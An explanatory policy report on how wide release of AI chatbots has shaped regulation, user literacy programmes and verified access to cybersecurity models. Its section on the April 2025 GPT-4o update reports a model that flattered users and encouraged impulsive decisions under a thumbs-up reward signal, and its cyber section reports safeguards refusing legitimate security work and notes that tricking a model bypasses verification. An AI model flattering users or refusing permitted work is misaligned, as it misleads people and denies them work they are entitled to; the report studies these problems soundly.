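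The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of that country. OpenAI had no EU office when it released ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the case. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court found that the Garante should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland once Ireland had recognised the subsidiary.

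It is unclear whether Ireland can punish what happened before then. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, are concerned that no authority may now be able to judge the conduct around ChatGPT's launch. They also warn that other foreign companies could release a product first and choose their regulator later. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, it issued a €158,000 fine in July to the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, partly over the company's protection of minors.

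The release caused the Italian case, since the Garante had nothing to investigate beforehand, but the release did not produce a new rule. The Garante had the most influence in the first weeks, when it could interrupt a hosted service and OpenAI wanted its Italian users back.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Complaints spread over the weekend, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

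OpenAI described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests had looked good, and in a trial comparing the two versions, the few users who received the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable results. It suspected that the problem came partly from a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers users gave a thumbs-up, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

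This episode supports wide release in one respect, because the public found within days what OpenAI's tests had missed. It also shows a weakness in learning from users, whose approval had helped to cause the problem and then helped to hide it in the trial. OpenAI did not need 500 million people to find it, because sycophancy was common in the new version and a few hundred conversations would probably have revealed it to anyone measuring it. Among other changes, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else, which is a form of staged release.

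### Conversations in crisis and the laws on companion chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often users showed signs of a mental health crisis. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

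The figures show how many vulnerable people a developer can affect by changing a model's manner, as OpenAI did in April. They do not show that ChatGPT caused these crises. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any week, and some may have found the chatbot helpful.

On 13 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, California adopted a law on companion chatbots, which people use for something like a personal relationship. The law requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue. New York had adopted a similar law in May, and it took effect in November.

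Deaths and the lawsuits that followed explain California's bill better than the GPT-4o update, which came after legislators introduced the bill in January 2025. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their child's. General release did lead to rules here, and fairly quickly, because legislators could not ignore the losses of particular families, whom a trial with vetted professionals would not have included.

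### How many users it takes to see a harm

Wide release can help developers discover rare harms, because the rarer a harm is, the more users it takes to see a case. Suppose a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, independently of one another. The chance that none of *n* users experiences it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of *p*, a developer needs about 3/*p* users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

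It takes about 300 users to find a harm that affects one user in 100, about 3,000 to find one that affects one in 1,000, and about 300,000 to find one that affects one in 100,000. Most private trials could not recruit 300,000 users, but ChatGPT passed a million in its first five days.

By the same formula, OpenAI would have needed to watch only about 4,300 users for a week to have a 95% chance of including someone with possible signs of psychosis or mania. For explicit signs of suicidal planning, it would have needed about 2,000. A moderately large staged release could have shown that people in crisis would turn to ChatGPT, provided that its users resembled the general public and someone was checking for these signs.

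Finding out whether the chatbot makes such crises more common is much harder. Suppose a new version raised the share of users who discuss suicidal planning each week from 0.15% to 0.18%. A developer would need nearly 290,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. At ChatGPT's size, the increase would amount to 240,000 more people a week. General release makes such comparisons possible, but only the developer can run them, so regulators depend on what it chooses to measure and disclose.

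The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the harm. If people notice only one case in ten, the number of users needed rises tenfold. Slow harms, such as loss of skill, may go unnoticed however many users there are.

Finding a harm this way also means letting it happen. However rare the harm is, we should expect three cases among 3/*p* users. If the harm is foolish praise, three cases are a very small harm to accept in order to discover a fault, and a developer that hosts its model can correct the fault within days. Wide release suits harms like this because they are common enough to appear quickly and mild enough to undo. If the harm is suicide, three cases would be terrible, and a smaller release with close monitoring is easier to justify.

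The method fails for rare and severe harms. Suppose one user in ten million would succeed in using a model to start an epidemic. A developer would need 30 million users to have a 95% chance of discovering this. By then the epidemic would have begun, and withdrawing the model would not stop it.

A period without disasters gives little reassurance either. If a million people use a model and none causes a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, by the same 95% standard. Among 800 million users, that would mean 2,400 disasters. This bound also assumes that future users will behave like past ones. Attackers learn from one another and models improve, so a year without disasters on one model is weak evidence of what people could do with its successor.

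## Teaching users: school programmes, literacy duties and experiments on skill

The argument for wide release depends on people becoming competent users, and better-informed citizens, by using AI. Some governments doubt that use alone will achieve this and have started teaching. Estonia gave its upper secondary students an AI tutor, Malta offered a free subscription to residents who finished a course, and the European Union made organisations responsible for what their staff know about AI.

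None of these programmes appears to have published a measurement of whether its users became more competent. Other researchers have run good experiments on skill, but most of them test the effect of access by giving a chatbot to only half of a group. To test the effect of teaching, researchers have to give everyone the chatbot and teach only half of them.

### Estonia's AI Leap

Students in Estonia got AI through general release before their schools had a policy on it. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for their studies by early 2024. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had never used it in their work. A national survey of 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12, *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025), also dates from 2024, so Estonia has an unusually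 good record of what pupils did before the government intervened.

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, began in 2025. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, its pilot year was meant to cover all 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, and 4,900 teachers. Its budget was €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. Teachers received training and premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in August 2025. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) shows that students were supposed to start on 1 September, but schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until an amendment in December. Students got their own application in late January 2026.

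GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* explains that the Estonian application runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes it, but the Estonian application first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing the application, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

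By March 2026, 7,700 of the 20,000 students in the pilot had activated accounts. Just under half of those used the application each week, which is less than a fifth of all students in the pilot. According to Apolitical, between 64% and 90% of students use commercial tools for schoolwork. Two months is a short time, and the programme does not try to increase use for its own sake. But it is hard to get students to use a tutor that withholds answers when they can easily open ordinary ChatGPT instead.

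Teachers have caught up quickly. In a spring survey of nearly 800 teachers in the programme, 95% had used AI at work, Õpetajate Leht reports, though those who responded may be keener than the rest. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), based on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools, describes the gap between schools as the most surprising finding. At some schools, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password.

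The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a large randomised trial of the application. They are using standardised tests and students' chat logs, and tracking motivation, persistence and self-regulation. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes the trial as a way to validate measures the three organisations built together. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026. OpenAI supplies the model and helps to evaluate it, which is a reason to publish the raw results.

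Before the trial began, Estonia already planned to extend the programme to vocational schools in 2026, so that expansion did not depend on the findings. But Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

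The programme's foundation also commissioned an independent analysis from the University of Tartu's ethics centre, which identified 12 risks, including unreliable assessment, weak data protection and damage to the Estonian language. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reports the main conclusion that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals direct the technology. This is sensible, but the analysis assesses risks and does not measure results. Even a favourable trial would mostly show that students learn their subjects better. The outcomes Apolitical lists do not include skill at noticing when an AI system is wrong.

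### Malta's course and subscription

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership "to roll out ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens". MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the page of the government authority that runs the programme, gives narrower terms. Participants need an electronic identity account and must complete three modules, on the fundamentals of AI, its use in everyday life and its use for learning. They then receive a personal licence, free for 12 months, which is revocable and which the authority has no duty to renew. They may not sell it or give it away.

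The programme is open to residents aged 14 and over, who can choose a Microsoft subscription instead of ChatGPT Plus. The course takes about two hours, according to Malta Daily's *Free Year Of ChatGPT Plus Or Microsoft Copilot For Everyone*. A user's guide by Zheng, *How to Claim One Year of ChatGPT Plus in Malta*, describes an exam for each module, then a questionnaire with rating scales that learners must fill in before claiming the subscription.

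The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports that more than 29,000 people started in the first seven weeks and 15,839, or about 55%, finished. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that by early November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished. That is an impressive number for a country of fewer than 600,000 people. Illum also reports that the government refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, calling it commercially sensitive, though the minister offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked for it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the price with the benefit.

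The course does not restrict access to AI, since anyone in Malta can use ChatGPT's free version or pay for Plus without taking it. The free year of Plus is a reward for two hours of study, and OpenAI gains users who may start paying when the year ends.

Dylan Seychell of the University of Malta, who leads the programme's research, wants it to do more than hand out subscriptions. Seychell's *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme* lists five skills that the programme measures: understanding how AI works, writing prompts, judging ethical questions, combining tools, and knowing when not to use AI. Each learner gets an anonymous profile, so researchers can compare age groups and regions. Seychell promised to publish the measuring instrument later in 2026 and admits the data contain almost nothing about people who never start the course.

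This could become the best national data on user competence anywhere. But to show that the course works, the researchers need scores from before it, or from similar people who have not yet taken it. They also need to test performance, because if the profiles come from the questionnaire with rating scales, they may measure how competent people feel rather than how competent they are.

### Article 4 of the AI Act

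Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers of AI systems and deployers (organisations that use them in their work) to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider their staff's training and experience, and the people on whom the system would be used. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces this text alongside a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, which gives "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy. The legislators therefore hoped for something close to the last steps of the argument for wide release, in which people who understand AI help to govern it.

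The duty did not last long in that form. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The package would have replaced the requirement with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The Council also wanted a voluntary approach, but two parliamentary committees voted in March 2026 to keep a legal obligation, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament also wanted governments to support literacy in the wider population.

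The compromise has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under the new article, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this a binding obligation of means, which requires organisations to make an effort but not to succeed.

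The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to the burden on companies, especially small ones, and to feedback that a strict duty did not suit every organisation. A three-person bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements probably should not have to test its staff. But the old wording at least referred to a sufficient level of literacy, which someone could have defined and tested, whereas a company can satisfy the new wording with a training video. The standard could still become more demanding, because the Commission must publish examples of how to comply and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

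Both versions of Article 4 leave out most users, because they cover people who use AI for an organisation but not, for example, a teenager asking ChatGPT about a rash. Parliament's proposal on the wider population would have come closer to the idea of democratic control, but the new article only directs the Commission and governments to help organisations meet their own duty.

### What access does without teaching

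In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

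When the models were given the full description and worked without a user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition.

The knowledge was lost in the conversations, where many users left out details that the model needed. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but among other suggestions, and users did not reliably pick it out. These are failures of user competence. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But that would improve the product, and people who had been using chatbots for two years had evidently not learned to supply the details themselves.

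Bastani and colleagues studied whether access to AI helps people learn, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used an AI tutor that was given teachers' hints and told not to give away the answer. A control group had only notes and textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

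| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it but worse once it was taken away, apparently because they had used it to get answers. They did not realise that they had learned less. The guarded tutor prevented this harm but did not raise exam scores, even though its users believed they had done better. This supports the design of Estonia's application, though students' enthusiasm for a tutor is poor evidence that it works.

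Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need most when an AI system writes the code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

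Scores varied with how the engineers used the assistant, which the average doesn't show. Engineers who handed it the whole task learned little, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it wrote, scored much better. This is weak evidence for a policy of teaching the second habit in schools and companies, because the sample was only 52 people split among several styles of use. The engineers also chose their own habits, and the more curious ones may have learned more with any tool. The difference is worth testing in an experiment.

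Two trials of tools designed for teaching are more encouraging. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that students using it scored roughly 15% higher than a control group in microeconomics, but that results varied by subject. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial by Google DeepMind of a guided mode of Gemini, which measured progress in mathematics among 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. A student could do well in either trial without getting better at judging a chatbot's answers.

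People may not know how well they are doing with AI. Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test with AI's help. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

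The researchers measured participants' knowledge but did not teach them anything, so the finding does not prove that learning about AI makes people overconfident. People who already trust their own judgement may instead read more about AI. The finding is still a concern for literacy courses, because a course that raises both knowledge and confidence could leave people worse at noticing errors.

### What teaching adds

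Puppart and Aru at the University of Tartu ran one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of teaching. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), final-year high school students solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. Students accepted wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students more likely to reject correct advice.

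The lesson seems to have taught students to be suspicious of answers in general, when they needed a way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as substituting a proposed solution back into the puzzle. A single text is very little teaching, and a term of practice might work better, but Malta's two-hour course is also much shorter than a term.

A richer programme in Nigeria had better results in a trial. For six weeks in June and July 2024, secondary school students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions guided by teachers. They then took a paper test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills, according to an account reposted by HumanProgress. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports an overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations, which is large for six weeks and would move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile.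 The control group had neither the chatbot nor the extra sessions with a teacher, so the trial cannot separate the effect of access to the chatbot from the effect of teaching. Written questions about AI also test knowledge more than skill.

Malta could settle much of this cheaply. The government could draw lots to decide which applicants take the course this month and which take it next month, then test everyone in between with puzzles like those in the Tartu experiment. If each person answered one puzzle and the course reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 52% to 42%, about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Malta has had about 50,000 applicants. Nobody would have to wait more than an extra month for the course. Those waiting could still use free ChatGPT, so the experiment would measure the effect of teaching on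 people who already have access.

Teaching may also change whether people want to use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel found across several studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, 2025). These people rated AI as less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, but were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at what it could do.

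If a course makes AI seem less magical, some of the people who take it may use AI less. A government that counts active subscriptions would record that as a failure, even though knowing when not to use a chatbot is one of the five skills on Seychell's list. The studies mostly compare people with different levels of knowledge, so they don't show how much a course would change anyone's behaviour.

### Do users hold better-informed views on regulation?

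There is little evidence here. No published experiment appears to have given some people access to a chatbot, withheld it from others and then compared how well the two groups understood questions of regulation. Surveys have compared users with non-users, but people who like AI are more likely to use it, so any difference in their views may have existed before they started using it.

Horowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2018 and 2020 for *Adopting AI* (2023). People who were familiar with AI and similar technologies were more likely to support autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not autonomous weapons. People were less supportive when the technology would take over a task in their own lives that they already knew how to do. Familiarity seems to make people's views more specific, which might be an improvement, but the surveys measured support for uses of AI, not understanding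 of the rules, and took place before ChatGPT's release.

A survey by the Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts may have had better reasons for their answer, and they may have wanted different rules, but more knowledge does not seem to change people's overall demand for regulation much.

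In Estonia, AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 upper secondary students at 18 schools between March and May 2026. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that the students wanted clear agreements on how to use AI, and most often stressed that it could not replace teachers and classmates. They also thought that AI often exposed problems that schools already had. These views are reasonable and draw on experience, but there was no comparison group, and students who had never used a chatbot might also have asked for clear rules.

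A better study would measure whether people's views are well informed, since being for or against regulation doesn't show how much someone knows. Researchers could ask whether people know what the current law requires, whether they can name a cost of the rule they favour, and whether their opinion changes when they learn that a factual belief behind it is false. They could compare people who had taken a course with people still waiting for one.

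The cases after ChatGPT's release also suggest that making good rules may take fewer competent users than advocates of wide release assume. Specialists found the gap in the AI Act and bereaved parents brought the lawsuits that preceded California's law on companion chatbots, while most users did neither. Skilled users may even resist regulation, because they benefit most from the product and suffer least from its mistakes.

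### Making access depend on competence

If using AI does not reliably make people competent, a developer or government could ask them to show competence before they get access. The EU requires people to pass an online exam of 40 multiple-choice questions before they fly most drones heavier than 250 grams. Malta's programme is a mild version for AI, since it subsidises people who pass but takes nothing away from those who fail.

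Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a much stricter system in which regulators or independent evaluation bodies, instead of developers, would sort AI systems into three tiers and decide who may use each.

| Tier | Purpose | Capability | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously, with downloadable weights |
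| AI for Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Substantial, below the frontier | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger systems |
| Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations, through structured access with full records |

The paper proposes that a regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on the danger of its field of use, and on its declared purpose and safety record. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings, written *T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>). A developer therefore cannot get a powerful system into the lowest tier by calling it educational. The paper also proposes a limit on how widely anyone may offer a system. The limit falls as capability, autonomy or danger increases, and rises with demonstrated safety.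 The paper gives no numbers for this limit, so the formula expresses a principle that regulators could not yet use to decide a case.

Toh and Jain's proposal is sometimes close to a driving licence for AI, but users in the upper tiers only have to prove who they are and what they want the system for, not that they can use it well. They expect people to learn in the lowest tier, where a small model would provide most of the educational value with little potential for misuse.

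It is doubtful that practice on weak models teaches the skill that matters most, which is catching mistakes. Weak models make obvious mistakes, such as GPT-2 describing fires burning under water, while stronger models make mistakes that look like good work. A student who has learned to catch only obvious mistakes may trust a stronger model too much. The rule that a system's highest rating sets its tier could also restrict useful teaching tools. Estonia's application has an educational purpose and a cautious manner, but it runs on a capable commercial model, so a regulator might well put it in a higher tier and require 16-year-olds to register.

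The scheme would also take a lot away from ordinary people. Companies now sell models at or near the frontier to anyone with a bank card, but under this proposal only vetted organisations would get them. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting the frontier concentrates capability in fewer hands, but argue that a broad middle tier and structured access for researchers and auditors would keep this manageable. Those measures would help a university laboratory more than they would help someone who uses a strong model at home to understand a legal letter.

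A real test of competence would also exclude people, some of them wrongly. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 applicants can use a system safely, and a test correctly classifies 80% of each group. It would fail 160 of the 200 unsafe applicants, but also 160 of the 800 safe ones, so half of the people it failed could have used the system safely. Those people would probably not be a random selection, because people with little schooling, poor eyesight or a different first language tend to do worse on written tests whatever their skill with the tool. In Malta, anyone without an electronic identity account cannot begin.

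These drawbacks are easier to accept when the test measures the relevant skill and failing means more practice instead of a ban. A person who wants to use a chatbot for medical questions could work through a few invented cases, some with wrong advice, and see which mistakes they missed. A developer could offer this inside the product without shutting anyone out. A compulsory exam makes more sense where a user's mistake would hurt other people, as with an AI agent that can move a company's money.

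No exam of this kind would stop deliberate misuse, because somebody who wants to break into a hospital's computers may be skilled enough with AI to pass easily. Keeping a dangerous capability from that person requires evidence about who they are and what they intend, which a test of skill cannot provide.

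## Verified access to cybersecurity models at OpenAI and Anthropic

The wording of a request about software flaws often doesn't reveal whether a defender or an attacker sent it. OpenAI gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code" in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made honest security work harder.

Security professionals routinely ask for things that sound criminal. They may need a working attack to test whether a program has been repaired. They take malware apart to learn how to detect it, and companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A model that refuses all such requests can't help with this work, while attackers can look for another model or a way around the refusals.

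Crude safeguards also block harmless requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of their code. The tool replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) was similarly blocked when asking about a worm that attacked Claude Code. These two anecdotes explain why both companies started asking who the user is, though they don't show how common such mistakes are.

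### Differential access and checks on demand

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*. Under this proposal, developers would give defenders better access to cyber capabilities than attackers get. They would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Some defenders would still get access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that they could prepare for attackers who will later have similar ones.

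The proposal also accounts for the defender's role and technical maturity. A small water utility may run critical systems but employ nobody who could use an advanced model, so a finished security product would help it more than direct access to one.

Google DeepMind has suggested checking a user's permission only when a request needs a dual-use capability, such as writing an attack. Anyone could use the model for ordinary work, and most people would never have to prove their identity because they never make such requests. The weakness is that the system must recognise when a check is necessary, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into pieces that each look ordinary.

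OpenAI and Anthropic use an approach between the two designs. People can use the public models without proving their profession, and can apply for verified access if the safeguards block their work. Approval covers a class of work rather than a single request.

### OpenAI's programme from February to August 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation. It expected many models with similar skills, including open-weight ones, to become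 widely available soon, so it wanted defenders to start early.

The April expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams added higher tiers. Individuals verified their identity, enterprises requested access for a team, and existing members could provide further proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the model for the highest tiers, refused less. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate requests, Axios reported. The new model could also reverse engineer compiled programs, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders need this because malware rarely comes with source code.

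In May OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to illustrate the difference between access levels.

| Request | Ordinary GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working attack to check a repair | Refuses, and offers a tool to detect vulnerable versions | Writes the attack and a test server to run it on | Not shown |
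| Run the attack on a live website | Not shown | Refuses, and offers a safe way to check one's own systems | Builds the tool and tests it on a local copy |

The example shows no check of who owned the live website. The remaining safeguards were OpenAI's earlier vetting of the customer, the customer's promise to attack only authorised targets, and monitoring.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every security test. The main benefit of passing further verification was therefore fewer refusals. This makes GPT-5.5's own refusals very important, because somebody who can trick it into answering gets much of the same help without applying.

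OpenAI moved GPT-5.5-Cyber from a limited preview to a full release in June (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). In August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers named Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Only approved users could access either model, even after GPT-5.5-Cyber's "full release".

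### What OpenAI asks for now

OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check that includes a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present and stores a secret that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI first told existing members to get one by 1 September, and later gave the deadline as 1 October.

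Organisations applying for access describe their security work, their capabilities and the account they will use. OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for work such as malware analysis and checking repairs. Daybreak Red, open only to organisations, also covers authorised attacks and gives access to the specialised models. Red members need separate approval for the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, and can use it only from internet addresses they have registered. Blue members get the same safeguards as the public on the general models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. An individual researcher who passes every check may therefore still have to do sensitive work on an older model.

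Reduced refusals are off by default, and the user has to turn them on for a request. This resembles Google DeepMind's suggestion, except that the user decides when to use the permission. The default should help prevent accidents, such as an employee's ordinary chatbot session producing an attack, but it does little to stop someone who intends to produce one.

OpenAI continues to monitor approved users, and its systems can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model. Individuals lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key, and must then repeat the identity check. OpenAI does not let its support staff override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company removed some individual Blue members after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee them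 access.

### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, which had classifiers that blocked high-risk security requests. Anthropic hoped to learn from running them how to release stronger models widely. The programme at first had a single level, which loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave selected defenders access to the Mythos models. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts stopped Anthropic from storing their data.

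In October the company merged the two schemes into three tiers, as set out in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins and developing attacks | 75 |
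| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes Mythos as Anthropic's most cyber-capable family. But Anthropic's own October guidance, *Cyber Verification Program*, described Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, as the company's most cyber-capable model. By then, verification affected whose requests the classifiers blocked more than who could use the strongest model.

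Individuals applying for Defense Access provide a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations prove that they are registered businesses and attest to certain security controls. Red Team applicants must provide more evidence, which varies by type of applicant. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company's own testing team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a scheme that pays people to report flaws and has run for at least a year. The team must also name its lead, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and provide professional certifications, published work or a redacted report. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can instead show a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent client work.

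These requirements test whether an applicant does security work, while a passport only establishes identity. An attacker could easily have a clean passport, but would need some effort to create a fake firm with a year's history and two certified testers.

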